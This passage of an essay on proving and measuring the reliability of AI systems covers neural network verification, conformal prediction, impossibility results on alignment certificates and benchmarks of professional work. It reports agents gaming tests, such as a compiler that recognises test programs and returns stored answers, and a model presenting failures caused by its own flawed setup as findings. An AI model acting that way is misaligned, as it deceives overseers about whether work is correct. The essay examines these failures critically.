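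A language model can help here because it can read the code and infer the missing rule. Anthropic contrasts this with fuzzing in an account of earlier work on Claude Opus 4.6. The model used past repairs to find similar unfixed bugs, and sometimes worked out from the code which input would break it.

Models can also turn the rules they infer into tests. In 2025, Anthropic presented an AI agent that reads a function's name, comments and documentation and infers properties its results should have. From a function called "sort", for example, the agent might infer that the output should be in ascending order. The agent then writes a program that checks the property on many generated inputs.

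This makes far more software testable, but the inferred rule is a guess at what somebody wanted. If the comments don't mention that former employees must lose access, the agent may never test for it. A person can usually confirm a reported bug, but a report with no bugs may mean only that the agent did not infer the right rule.

### When passing the tests becomes the goal

The bound also assumes that nobody chose the program because it passed these tests. Suppose an AI agent writes 100 versions of a program, each of which fails on a different 1% of inputs, and runs them all on the same 300 tests. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing every test (0.99³⁰⁰), but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is over 99%. If the agent delivers that version, users get a program that passed every test but still fails on 1% of inputs.

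An agent that can read the tests can pass them by storing the right answers in the program it writes, as de Moura says Claude did in its C compiler. A compiler that recognises a test program and returns a stored answer will pass that test every time, but passing doesn't show whether it compiles any other program correctly.

Testers can restore the bound by picking new inputs after the agent has finished. If the agent will make another attempt, they must keep those inputs secret or replace them. New inputs prevent the agent from passing with memorised answers, but they don't help if the tests measure only part of what people want.

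METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this second difficulty in open-source software projects. In 2025 it found that an AI agent's changes often passed the projects' own tests, but none of the passing changes it reviewed was ready to merge. Typical problems were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code.

In 2026 METR asked maintainers to review changes that agents had written for a standard set of programming problems. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. METR allowed for maintainers being inconsistent and rejecting some human-written changes that their projects had accepted. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. But a higher test score would not show that they do, because the rejected changes had also passed the tests.

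## What can be proved about programs with probabilistic outputs

An AI agent that repairs the same bug twice will usually write two different repairs, and one may be right and the other wrong. People often conclude that nobody can prove anything about such a system because its outputs are probabilistic. But the word covers four separate things:

- The program makes random choices as it runs.
- The program learned its behaviour from data, so no programmer wrote the rules it follows.
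- The program gets some inputs right and others wrong, so its success rate depends on which inputs arrive.
- Nobody has specified what a right output is.

A system that drafts contracts has all four features, but they are not equally serious obstacles to proof.

### Random choices

The Miller-Rabin test checks whether a large odd number n is prime, which encryption software often needs to know when it creates keys. The program first halves n − 1 until it reaches an odd number d, so that n − 1 = 2ˢ·d. In each round it picks a random whole number a from 1 to n − 1, computes the s numbers aᵈ, a²ᵈ, a⁴ᵈ and so on, and divides each by n. If the first remainder is 1 or any remainder is n − 1, n passes the round.

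A prime passes every round. A composite number (one that is not prime) can pass too, but Michael Rabin proved that at most a quarter of the possible values of a allow this. For n = 9, the program computes a, a² and a⁴. If it picks a = 2, the remainders are 2, 4 and 7, so 9 fails. Only a = 1 and a = 8 let 9 pass, which is two choices out of eight. The rounds are independent, so a composite number passes k of them with probability at most

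4⁻ᵏ

After 20 rounds, the probability that a composite number passes is less than one in a trillion. The theorem covers every composite number, including any an attacker chooses, because the probability comes from the program's own random choices and not from the inputs it receives in use. Choosing a at random gives a stronger guarantee than using fixed values. If the program always used 2, 3, 5 and 7 for a, an attacker could submit 3,215,031,751, which is composite but passes all four rounds. The theorem assumes that the random numbers are unpredictable, so the random number generator is part of the trusted base.

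Language models would be hard to verify even without randomness. A model computes a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, but its operator can make it always pick the most probable token. The same prompt then gives the same output, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding. A system run this way drafts one contract for each deal, but proving that the contract is good is no easier.

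### Interval bounds on a neural network

A neural network multiplies its inputs by learned numbers, called parameters, adds up the results and applies simple functions to them. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A typical network takes a fixed number of steps on an input of fixed size, so it always finishes. Proving more is difficult because nobody designed the parameters. The author of a binary search can explain why each line is there and turn the explanation into a loop invariant, but a network's developers usually have no such explanation, so verification tools calculate directly with the parameters.

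The simplest method tracks the range of every number in the network. Take a small network with two inputs:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ is between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference x₁ − x₂ is between 0.3 and 0.7.
2. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
3. The output y is therefore at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

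These few additions and subtractions cover infinitely many inputs. The bound is sound, meaning that no permitted input gives a y outside it, but it is loose. Since both terms are positive, y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is between 0.8 and 1.2. An output of 0.6 would need x₁ to be 0.9 in the first term and 1.1 in the second. The bound includes 0.6 because the method does not account for both terms containing the same x₁.

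If the specification requires y ≥ 0.5, this bound proves it. The bound is too loose to prove y ≥ 0.7, although that is also true. A tool can then split the range of x₁ and analyze 0.9 to 1.0 and 1.0 to 1.1 separately. Each half gives a range for y of 0.7 to 1.3, which proves y ≥ 0.7.

Keeping track of shared inputs also gives tighter bounds. Write x₁ = 1 + 0.1a and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.1b, where a and b are between −1 and 1. Then

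y = (1.5 + 0.1a + 0.1b) − (0.5 + 0.1a − 0.1b) = 1 + 0.2b

The a cancels, leaving the exact range 0.8 to 1.2. A set described this way is a zonotope. If the input of a ReLU can be either positive or negative, the tool has to approximate. It uses a straight line plus an allowance for the error, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains. For example, for z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) equals z/2 plus something between 0 and 1/2. In a network with many layers, these allowances can add up until the final bound is useless.

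### Exact methods and their cost

An exact method avoids the approximation by splitting each uncertain ReLU into two cases, one where its input is positive and one where it is not. Within each combination of cases the network is linear, so standard algorithms can quickly check whether any input violates the specification. But m uncertain ReLUs give up to 2ᵐ combinations, which for m = 300 is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

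Tools can rule out most combinations without examining them one by one, but Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can settle every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. Developers of tools for large networks therefore usually accept that the tools will sometimes reach no answer.

The problem is NP-hard because a network can encode a logical formula, so that a certain output is possible only if some choice of true-or-false values makes the formula true. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verification tools, includes 100 such networks, whose formulas have up to 100 variables each. Four tools solved all 100 networks in 2026. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it does not show that any particular network is too hard to verify.

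### The 2026 verification competition

The competition's main track in July 2026 had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The tool combines bounds similar to those above with repeated splitting. Some of its results were:

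| Network's task | Parameters | Property | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 186 of 186 |
| Predictions for databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | Mainly that the prediction error stays within a limit | 194 of 194 |
| Recognising objects in photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | The label stays the same when selected pixels change slightly | 18 of 18 |
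| Recognising objects with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when any colour value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Classifying sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right class | 1,080 of 1,080 |

When researchers first published the ACAS Xu problems, some took days and others never finished. The 2026 competition allowed about two minutes for each, and three tools solved them all.

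A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The transformers, which have the same basic design as language models, are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16 but harder to verify. This is partly because their operations are harder to bound, and partly because the people who set the problems had removed any that a simple method could easily solve.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But almost none of these problems has a known counterexample, so they would rarely expose a tool that wrongly reports a proof. ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers in other parts of the competition, and no other tool came close to its result on the transformers.

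The tools are part of the trusted base. The organisers recorded incorrect or unsupported answers from eight of the thirteen tools, although a single bug in one unfinished tool probably accounts for most of these answers. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can't check a reported proof this way. The competition doesn't yet require tools to output proofs that a separate checker could examine. Many methods also assume exact arithmetic, while the networks run with rounded numbers. Vibecheck, a tool that Claude wrote in two months, settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors and came second.

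The sentence problems are the closest to professional work with language. They come from questions about whether a chatbot is human and from requests for medical advice. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the numbers. The property covers a box containing the numbers for all the paraphrases the researchers generated. For 662 of the 1,080 boxes the property was false, although the counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence. Where it was true, the proof doesn't cover a new paraphrase that falls outside the box, or any mistake the language model makes in producing the numbers.

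Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied related methods to the whole of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They bounded its output when the numbers that represent the input text change slightly. The changes they mainly studied are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so those bounds cover no text except the original. The bounds for the whole model depend on an error estimate from samples, doubled for safety, so they are not proved, although Zhang and colleagues describe all their certified results as sound. A search for counterexamples found none, which is useful evidence from testing.

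### Proofs of average accuracy

A network can be useful without being right on every input in a region. If its inputs have a known distribution and each input has a known right answer, its average accuracy is an exact number, and one can prove a lower bound on it.

For a small task, the simplest proof is to run the network on every input. A network that picks the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, which a computer can check easily. With 20 numbers, it would have more than 10³⁶, which is too many to check.

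*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses an understanding of the network's internals to shorten such proofs. As a simplified example, suppose a network picks the larger of two digits, and researchers can show from its parameters that it is always right when the digits differ by at least 2. Of the 100 possible pairs, 10 have equal digits and 18 differ by 1, so the network is at least 72% accurate. It may be right every time, but proving this would require a better explanation of how it handles close pairs.

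In the full method, a program takes the network's parameters and a proposed explanation of how they work, and calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to test the explanation, because a more faithful one gives a higher bound or a shorter proof. The program assumes the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, so a wrong explanation can weaken the bound but cannot make it false.

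Gross and colleagues studied single-layer transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. The main obstacle to extending the work to larger networks was that small errors with no recognisable pattern accumulated, and assuming the worst about all of them at once made the bounds much weaker. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) continued the work, but nobody has come close to proving the average accuracy of a modern language model on a professional task. Such a proof would also need an exact description of the inputs that clients will send.

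### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about future cases without analyzing the network. Suppose an AI system classifies each invoice by giving a probability to each of 20 expense categories. An accountant has already found the right category for 99 invoices that the system did not train on.

1. For each of the 99 invoices, compute a score: 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the right category.
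2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new invoice, output every category whose score is at most 0.7, that is, every category with a probability of at least 0.3.

The resulting set contains the right category with a probability of at least 90% if every order of the 100 scores (the new invoice's and the other 99) is equally likely. The new score then has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no greater than 0.7. In general, for n past cases and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

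The proof assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. It assumes nothing about how the system works or how good it is. A useless system that gave each of 20 categories a probability of 5% would output all 20 every time and still satisfy the guarantee.

The 90% is also an average over all invoices. If one invoice in ten is of an unusual kind, the set could contain the right category for 98% of ordinary invoices and only 18% of unusual ones. If the company starts a new line of business, or a fraudster designs an invoice to mislead the system, the cases are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee no longer holds. The Miller-Rabin test avoids this problem because it generates its own random numbers, whereas conformal prediction depends on new cases being similar to earlier ones.

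Two tools in VNN-COMP use conformal prediction for networks too large for their other methods. Ladner and colleagues note that for one of these tools, this gives only a probabilistic guarantee, which can show that few inputs in a region violate a property but not that none do.

Conformal prediction also needs a right answer for each past case. The accountant can supply one for an invoice. A lawyer who reviews 99 past contracts can say which are acceptable, but usually can't name a single right draft for each deal.

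### Safe, trusted and general systems

Several recent papers argue that certain guarantees about AI are impossible in principle. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can have three properties at once, which they define as follows:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer.
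- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI, or artificial general intelligence, if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their main example is a system A that judges whether programs always finish. They adapt the proof about the halting problem by constructing a program G that contains A:

```
G:
    if A(G) = "always finishes":  loop forever
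    else:                         stop
```

If A answered "always finishes", the answer would be false, so a safe A never gives it and G stops at once. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can therefore prove that G finishes. But A can never answer "always finishes", so it is not an AGI under the definition.

This version assumes that A always stops. In the general version, G takes a complete record of a run of A as its input, so it never has to run A itself. One step of that proof is flawed. Panigrahy and Sharan derive a contradiction from G giving two different outputs for the same input, but G would keep calling itself and give no output. The theorem is still true, because if G never finishes, A's claim that G finishes is false, so A isn't safe.

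The comparison with humans is weaker than it sounds. The human's proof assumes that A is safe, so its conclusion may be false if A is not. A second AI system that made the same assumption could also give the right answer about G. A program that loops forever whenever a particular engineer certifies it would defeat that engineer in the same way. Panigrahy and Sharan say they do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general.

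Time limits and tolerance for error don't remove the problem completely. Panigrahy and Sharan also show that, for any time limit T, there is a question about whether a program stops within T steps whose answer has a short proof, but A needs almost T steps to answer it. In another version, A may answer at random, as long as the frequency of each answer is within 0.25 of the true probability. Even then, some program stops with a probability of at least 99%, but A must always decline to answer.

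All of these problems involve programs that contain A. A system that advises aircraft or sorts invoices never receives such a problem, so the theorem does not limit what people can prove about it. The theorem also does not rule out human-level performance, since a system could fail on G and still draft contracts better than every lawyer.

### Certificates of alignment

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no procedure for deciding whether an AI system is aligned can be at once sound (it never approves a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and fast (its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system). The paper defines an aligned system as one that scores highly enough on some mathematically defined objective.

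One part of the argument rests on Katz's NP-hardness result and, for systems that can run any program, on Rice's theorem. Both results are solid, but they apply to procedures that must work for every system, while each ACAS Xu proof concerns a single system. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. In one set of VNN-COMP tests, an image classifier trained this way labelled 83.5% of photographs correctly. For 66% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN proved that the label was right and would stay the same under small changes to the image. It ran out of time on 6.6%.

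The other part of Agarwal's argument is weak. Agarwal notes that a fast procedure can try only finitely many inputs, and concludes that it can't tell an aligned system from a misaligned one that behaves the same on those inputs. In Agarwal's example, a system outputs 1 if x > θ and 0 otherwise, and it is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Trying inputs can't distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06 unless one of the inputs falls between them.

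But Agarwal defines the procedure as receiving the system itself, including θ, so it can check whether θ ≤ 0.05. That check is sound, complete and fast. The argument is correct for testers who see only outputs, but it doesn't apply to methods that read the parameters, such as interval bounds, which cover infinitely many inputs without testing any of them.

Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs. Interval bounds proved the desired property on no more than 49% of the region. This does not confirm a limit on all fast procedures, because a loose bound would fall short even if the property held throughout the region. An exact tool could probably determine whether the property holds for a network this small.

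Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument to finite machines using Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every logical statement whether it is true in all finite structures. This limits attempts to find one procedure for all possible machines. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can verify a single fixed finite system, although the check may take far too long. Any actual computer running a particular version of an AI system is such a system.

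Gumbau Mezquita also argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive when a system rewrites itself, and concludes that only a system that has stopped developing new behaviour can have a lasting certificate. That conclusion goes too far, because engineers could require a machine-checked proof of the property before the system installs each new version. The system would lose some harmless improvements that it couldn't prove safe, but it could still change. Gumbau Mezquita discusses safeguards of this kind and fairly describes them as sacrificing generality, speed or exactness.

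### The missing specification

These impossibility results concern how hard it is to decide whether a system meets a specification. Agarwal, for example, assumes that alignment has a mathematical definition, but for much professional work nobody has a mathematical definition of correct performance.

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that this makes perfectly safe machine learning logically impossible. According to Yao, people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules, yet they could make it safe only with examples that cover all those rules. The first premise isn't always true. Some of the database networks in VNN-COMP predict where a record is stored, and their developers chose machine learning even though they can state exactly how large an error they will accept. The second premise is also doubtful, since people can often recognise a bad contract without being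 able to list every rule it breaks. But Yao is right that people turn to machine learning for work such as drafting contracts partly because nobody can write the rules down.

Researchers who verify image classifiers face the same difficulty. They have no formula for what a stop sign looks like, so they usually prove instead that if the network recognises the sign in a particular photograph, it also recognises it after any small change to the pixels. This is useful, but it doesn't prove that the network can tell stop signs from other things, because a network that labelled every photograph "stop sign" would have the same property for every photograph of a stop sign. The transformers in VNN-COMP classify only about 60% of test images correctly, even though their labels can often be proved to stay the same after small changes.

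This is why the missing specification is the deepest of the four obstacles. Exact theorems can be proved about programs that make random choices. Faster computers and better algorithms let researchers verify larger learned networks, and records of past work can show which inputs are likely to arrive. But even with a tool that could instantly prove any true statement about a language model, somebody would still have to supply the statement.

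## Human-level performance on professional tasks as a claim to be proved

One obvious statement to prove about a system that drafts contracts is that it works as well as a lawyer. AI companies already make such claims. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". Such a claim can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

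### Four claims about professional quality

Somebody who calls a system as good as a professional may mean that its work is:

- **As good on average:** over a stated set of tasks, its results are on average at least as good as those of experts.
- **Competent on every task:** no result in the set is worse than a competent professional would deliver.
- **Up to the standard of care:** the work meets the minimum that the law requires of members of the profession.
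- **Right:** the contract protects the client as intended, or the patient has the disease that the system diagnosed.

A system can be better than experts on average and still be incompetent on some tasks. Suppose a lawyer and an AI system each draft 100 contracts, and experts mark them out of 10. The lawyer scores 7 every time. The system scores 8 on 95 contracts and 0 on the other five. Its average is higher, at 7.6, but five clients get worthless contracts because the system left out the buyer's duty to pay.

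To support the claim about averages, researchers need a random sample of tasks and judges who mark consistently. The claim about every task is much harder to support. Researchers would have to test each task several times, since the system may write a different draft on the next attempt, and for tasks outside the sample they could only bound how often it fails. For this claim, "a competent professional" also has to mean a fixed minimum standard. If it meant a particular rival, two equally good lawyers compared with each other would both fail, because each would write the worse draft about half the time.

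English courts take the standard of care for doctors from a 1957 case, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors in the same field would accept what the doctor did as proper. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that this body's opinion must withstand logical analysis. The evidence is therefore mostly testimony from other professionals about how the doctor reached a decision and what the doctor could have known.

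Work can meet this standard and still be wrong. A doctor may prescribe the drug that every colleague would have chosen to a patient with an allergy that no test could have revealed. A doctor who guesses correctly can still fall below the standard. To show that work is right, somebody has to compare it with a known answer, such as a biopsy result that settles a diagnosis, or wait for the outcome.

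### Sifakis's replacement test

Joseph Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for model checking, an automatic method of formal verification. In *Testing System Intelligence* (2023), he proposes judging a system by whether it can successfully replace another, such as a human, in a given task and context. Turing's test depends on whether a questioner can tell a machine from a person in conversation, whereas Sifakis's test requires people to set criteria for success at the task. For example, a system that replaces a driver must arrive safely and obey the traffic laws, whether or not it sounds human.

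Replacing a professional usually takes more than producing a good document. A lawyer may notice that the client has forgotten to mention a second shareholder, ask about it, and refuse to continue without an answer. A system that drafts better contracts than the lawyer when given complete instructions might do none of this.

The result also depends on how long the trial lasts. An office that uses a system for a month will learn about its common mistakes, but not about one that leads to a lawsuit every ten years. Sifakis accepts that people can validate intelligent systems only within limits, and wants new theory to extend rigorous testing to such systems.

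### The argument that nobody can rely on unproved systems

If nobody can prove any of these claims about a system, it may seem that nobody should rely on it. The full argument has four steps:

1. A proof that work is correct needs a formal specification.
2. For much professional work, the standard lies in expert judgement or in effects on the world, and no formal specification expresses it.
3. So nobody can prove that this work is correct.
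4. So nobody can rely on a system that does it.

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a formal specification, so it can't be done without one. But people can specify just part of a job and prove that a system does that part correctly, such as keeping the dates in a contract consistent.

Whether a formal specification can express the standard depends on the task:

| What decides whether the work is good | Example | What people can prove | What they have to measure or judge |
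|---|---|---|---|
| A formal criterion | Code written to a specification | That the code meets the specification | Whether the specification describes what the client wanted |
| A measurable outcome | A forecast of whether a bill will pass | That a program calculates the forecasts' scores correctly | How well the forecasts score |
| Expert judgement alone | Advice on whether to settle a lawsuit | That every quotation from a statute is accurate | Whether the advice is sound |

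Forecasts can be scored exactly, but only after the events have happened or failed to happen. A common measure is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.7 · 0.3² + 0.3 · 0.7² = 0.21, and one who says 90% will average 0.7 · 0.1² + 0.3 · 0.9² = 0.25. A short calculation proves that stating the true probability always gives the best average score. It does not prove that a particular system knows the true probabilities, so people have to test that by comparing many of its forecasts with what happened.

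Legal advice often lacks even this kind of evidence. A client who settles a lawsuit never learns how the court would have decided. Even a client who loses in court may have received good advice, because a case with a 70% chance of success fails three times in ten. Lawyers therefore judge advice largely by asking what other lawyers think of it.

People can sometimes turn a matter of judgement into a formal one. In *Catala* (2021), Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko presented a programming language for translating statutes into code. They used it on the rules for French family benefits and found a bug in the official program. This worked because the law sets out how to calculate the benefit. A duty to act "reasonably" would be much harder to translate, since legislators use such words to leave the decision to a judge.

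The third step is therefore true of the parts of a job that nobody has specified, and only until somebody specifies them. The last step does not follow, because it also assumes that people can rely only on what somebody has proved. People rely on unproved things every day. Passengers ride in driverless cars because of the cars' crash record, and patients take prescribed medicines although nobody has proved that their doctor prescribes correctly.

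### How people come to rely on professionals

Four arrangements give clients reason to rely on a professional:

- **Licensing.** Examiners test candidates on a sample of questions, and the profession admits those who pass and complete their training.
- **Supervision.** A senior colleague checks a beginner's work, and checks less of it as the beginner's record grows.
- **Audit.** Somebody reviews a sample of finished work, as tax authorities do with tax returns.
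- **Liability.** A client who suffers from negligent work can sue, an insurer usually pays, and a regulator can take away the licence.

Organisations can use all four with AI systems, but they learn less from examining a system than from examining a person. Examiners assume that somebody who can answer difficult questions about contract law would also notice that two pages of a contract are missing. Long experience with people supports this, but AI systems combine strengths and weaknesses differently. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other language models. GPT-6 Astra gave those models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A researcher able to write the code for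 such an experiment would usually have suspected the setup.

Unlike a human professional, a system also cannot pay damages or lose a career over its mistakes. The company that sells it or the firm that uses it can be held liable, which gives them a reason to check its work.

Defenders of the argument can reply that these arrangements work partly because professionals make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model make the same ones. If 1,000 law firms interpret the same new clause, and each firm's lawyer independently has a 5% chance of misreading it, about 50 firms will get it wrong, and more than 80 almost never will. If the firms all use one model with the same 5% chance of error, and every copy reads the clause the same way, there is a 95% chance that no firm gets it wrong and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is 50 firms in both cases, but an insurer that can easily pay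 50 claims may not survive 1,000, and a client who asks another firm for a second opinion will get the same mistake.

Using models from different companies helps only if the models make different mistakes. Models trained on similar data may fail on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did.

Human professionals share mistakes too, because they learn from the same teachers and textbooks. European doctors, for example, bled their patients for centuries. Having many copies of one model also has advantages. Testers who give 3,000 cases to one copy learn about all the others, but they would learn little about other lawyers from 3,000 cases handled by one lawyer. When a company finds a mistake, it can fix every copy at once.

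Shared errors therefore don't show that nobody can rely on an unproved system, but they do mean that an error rate acceptable in one lawyer may be too high for a model that serves thousands of firms. The firms also need a way to notice a widespread mistake early, such as an audit that compares cases from many of them.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Relying on a system that has not been proved correct requires evidence of how well it works. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of whether models match experts on average. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, supplied 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with an expert's finished result. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

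For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's result with the expert's without being told which was the model's. A single comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people judged each attempt. The judges rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

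Because these figures count ties as well as wins, a score just over 50% would not show that a model equals the experts. If 20% of comparisons are ties, a model that scores 51% has won 31% and lost 49%. The model that scored 70.9% lost 29.1%. Unless more than 40% of its comparisons were ties, it won more often than it lost, which is good evidence that it was at least as good as the experts on average on these tasks.

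The comparisons can't show that a model is competent on every task, because the judges ranked its work against an expert's. A contract that loses because of a fatal omission counts the same as one that loses because of an ugly layout. The model may also win with an unacceptable draft if the expert's is worse.

The judges agreed with each other 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen between two results at random. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automatic grader, which agreed with the human judges 66% of the time. They note that the judges considered style and appearance as well as accuracy, and may have recognised some models from traits such as Claude's use of the first person. When they instructed GPT-5 to check its work for mistakes and bad formatting, its score rose by 5 percentage points.

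The tasks leave out work that depends on conversations with colleagues, unwritten knowledge or a company's own software. Each request also contains all the information needed, so a model never has to notice that something, such as a shareholder, is missing. A high score is therefore not enough to pass Sifakis's test.

Results also depend on which tasks researchers choose. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to select fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does. They prefer fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most. Their 206 tasks include chip design and finance but no government or real estate work. A chip designer would therefore learn more from GDPx than from GDPval, and a property manager would learn less.

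*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses larger projects and a stricter standard. It includes 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as designing products and developing games. A panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept each result, according to *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025). The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of them, and the worst on 0.8%. By mid-2026, before the release of the strongest current models, the best score was still below 5%, according to *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (HCAMag).

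In late 2025, the best models nearly matched experts on GDPval but failed almost every project in the Remote Labor Index. The results are compatible because human-level performance depends on the tasks and how they are judged. A seven-hour task with full instructions is easier than building a complete game, and a client may be unwilling to pay for work that is almost as good as an expert's.

### Epoch AI's tests of its own work

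Epoch AI judges models by the standards it applies to its employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October 2026 study in which six models attempted 11 tasks from the organisation's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff marked each result against a list of requirements. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task to the model.

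The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it. They add that 65% does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since the requirements they met may have been the easy ones. For example, the models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

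In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others. None of the six met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the strongest models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

Epoch has also removed one task, making basic charts, from its set because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch removes every task that models master, the models will always appear to fail at the rest. The study therefore shows that models still fail at many tasks, but not what share of the organisation's work they could do.

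A model can meet most requirements and still complete almost no tasks, because one serious failure is enough to spoil a result. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently with 90% probability, it meets all of them 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Claude Fable 5 had the highest average score on AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from projects that would take people weeks. But it met every requirement on 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

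### METR's time horizons

METR uses the time that people need for a task as a measure of its difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it first estimates how long a human expert would take for each task. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the probability is one half. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

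A model with a horizon of 27 hours might succeed every time on half of 27-hour tasks and never on the rest, so it does not necessarily have an even chance on any particular one. The horizon also does not mean that the model can work for 27 hours without help, or that it needs that long.

A client who needs high reliability would have to use much shorter tasks. Suppose the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, which makes b about 0.86. The curve then gives these results:

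| Required chance of success | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 95% | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

The last two rows are only a rough guide, because a smooth curve may not describe rare failures on short tasks. But they show how a model can have a horizon of more than three working days and still need somebody to check its work on a one-hour task.

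The measurements for long tasks have also been very uncertain. METR (2026) enlarged its earlier set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 would take people eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that METR often had to guess how long these would take people. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Most of METR's tasks involve software, so the horizon does not apply directly to other professions, or even to programmers' daily work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with OpenAI and Google data on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Everyday work is messier than a test task. Similarly, project maintainers rejected many AI-written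 changes that had passed the automatic tests.

### Checkable and open-ended work

Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation. They also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

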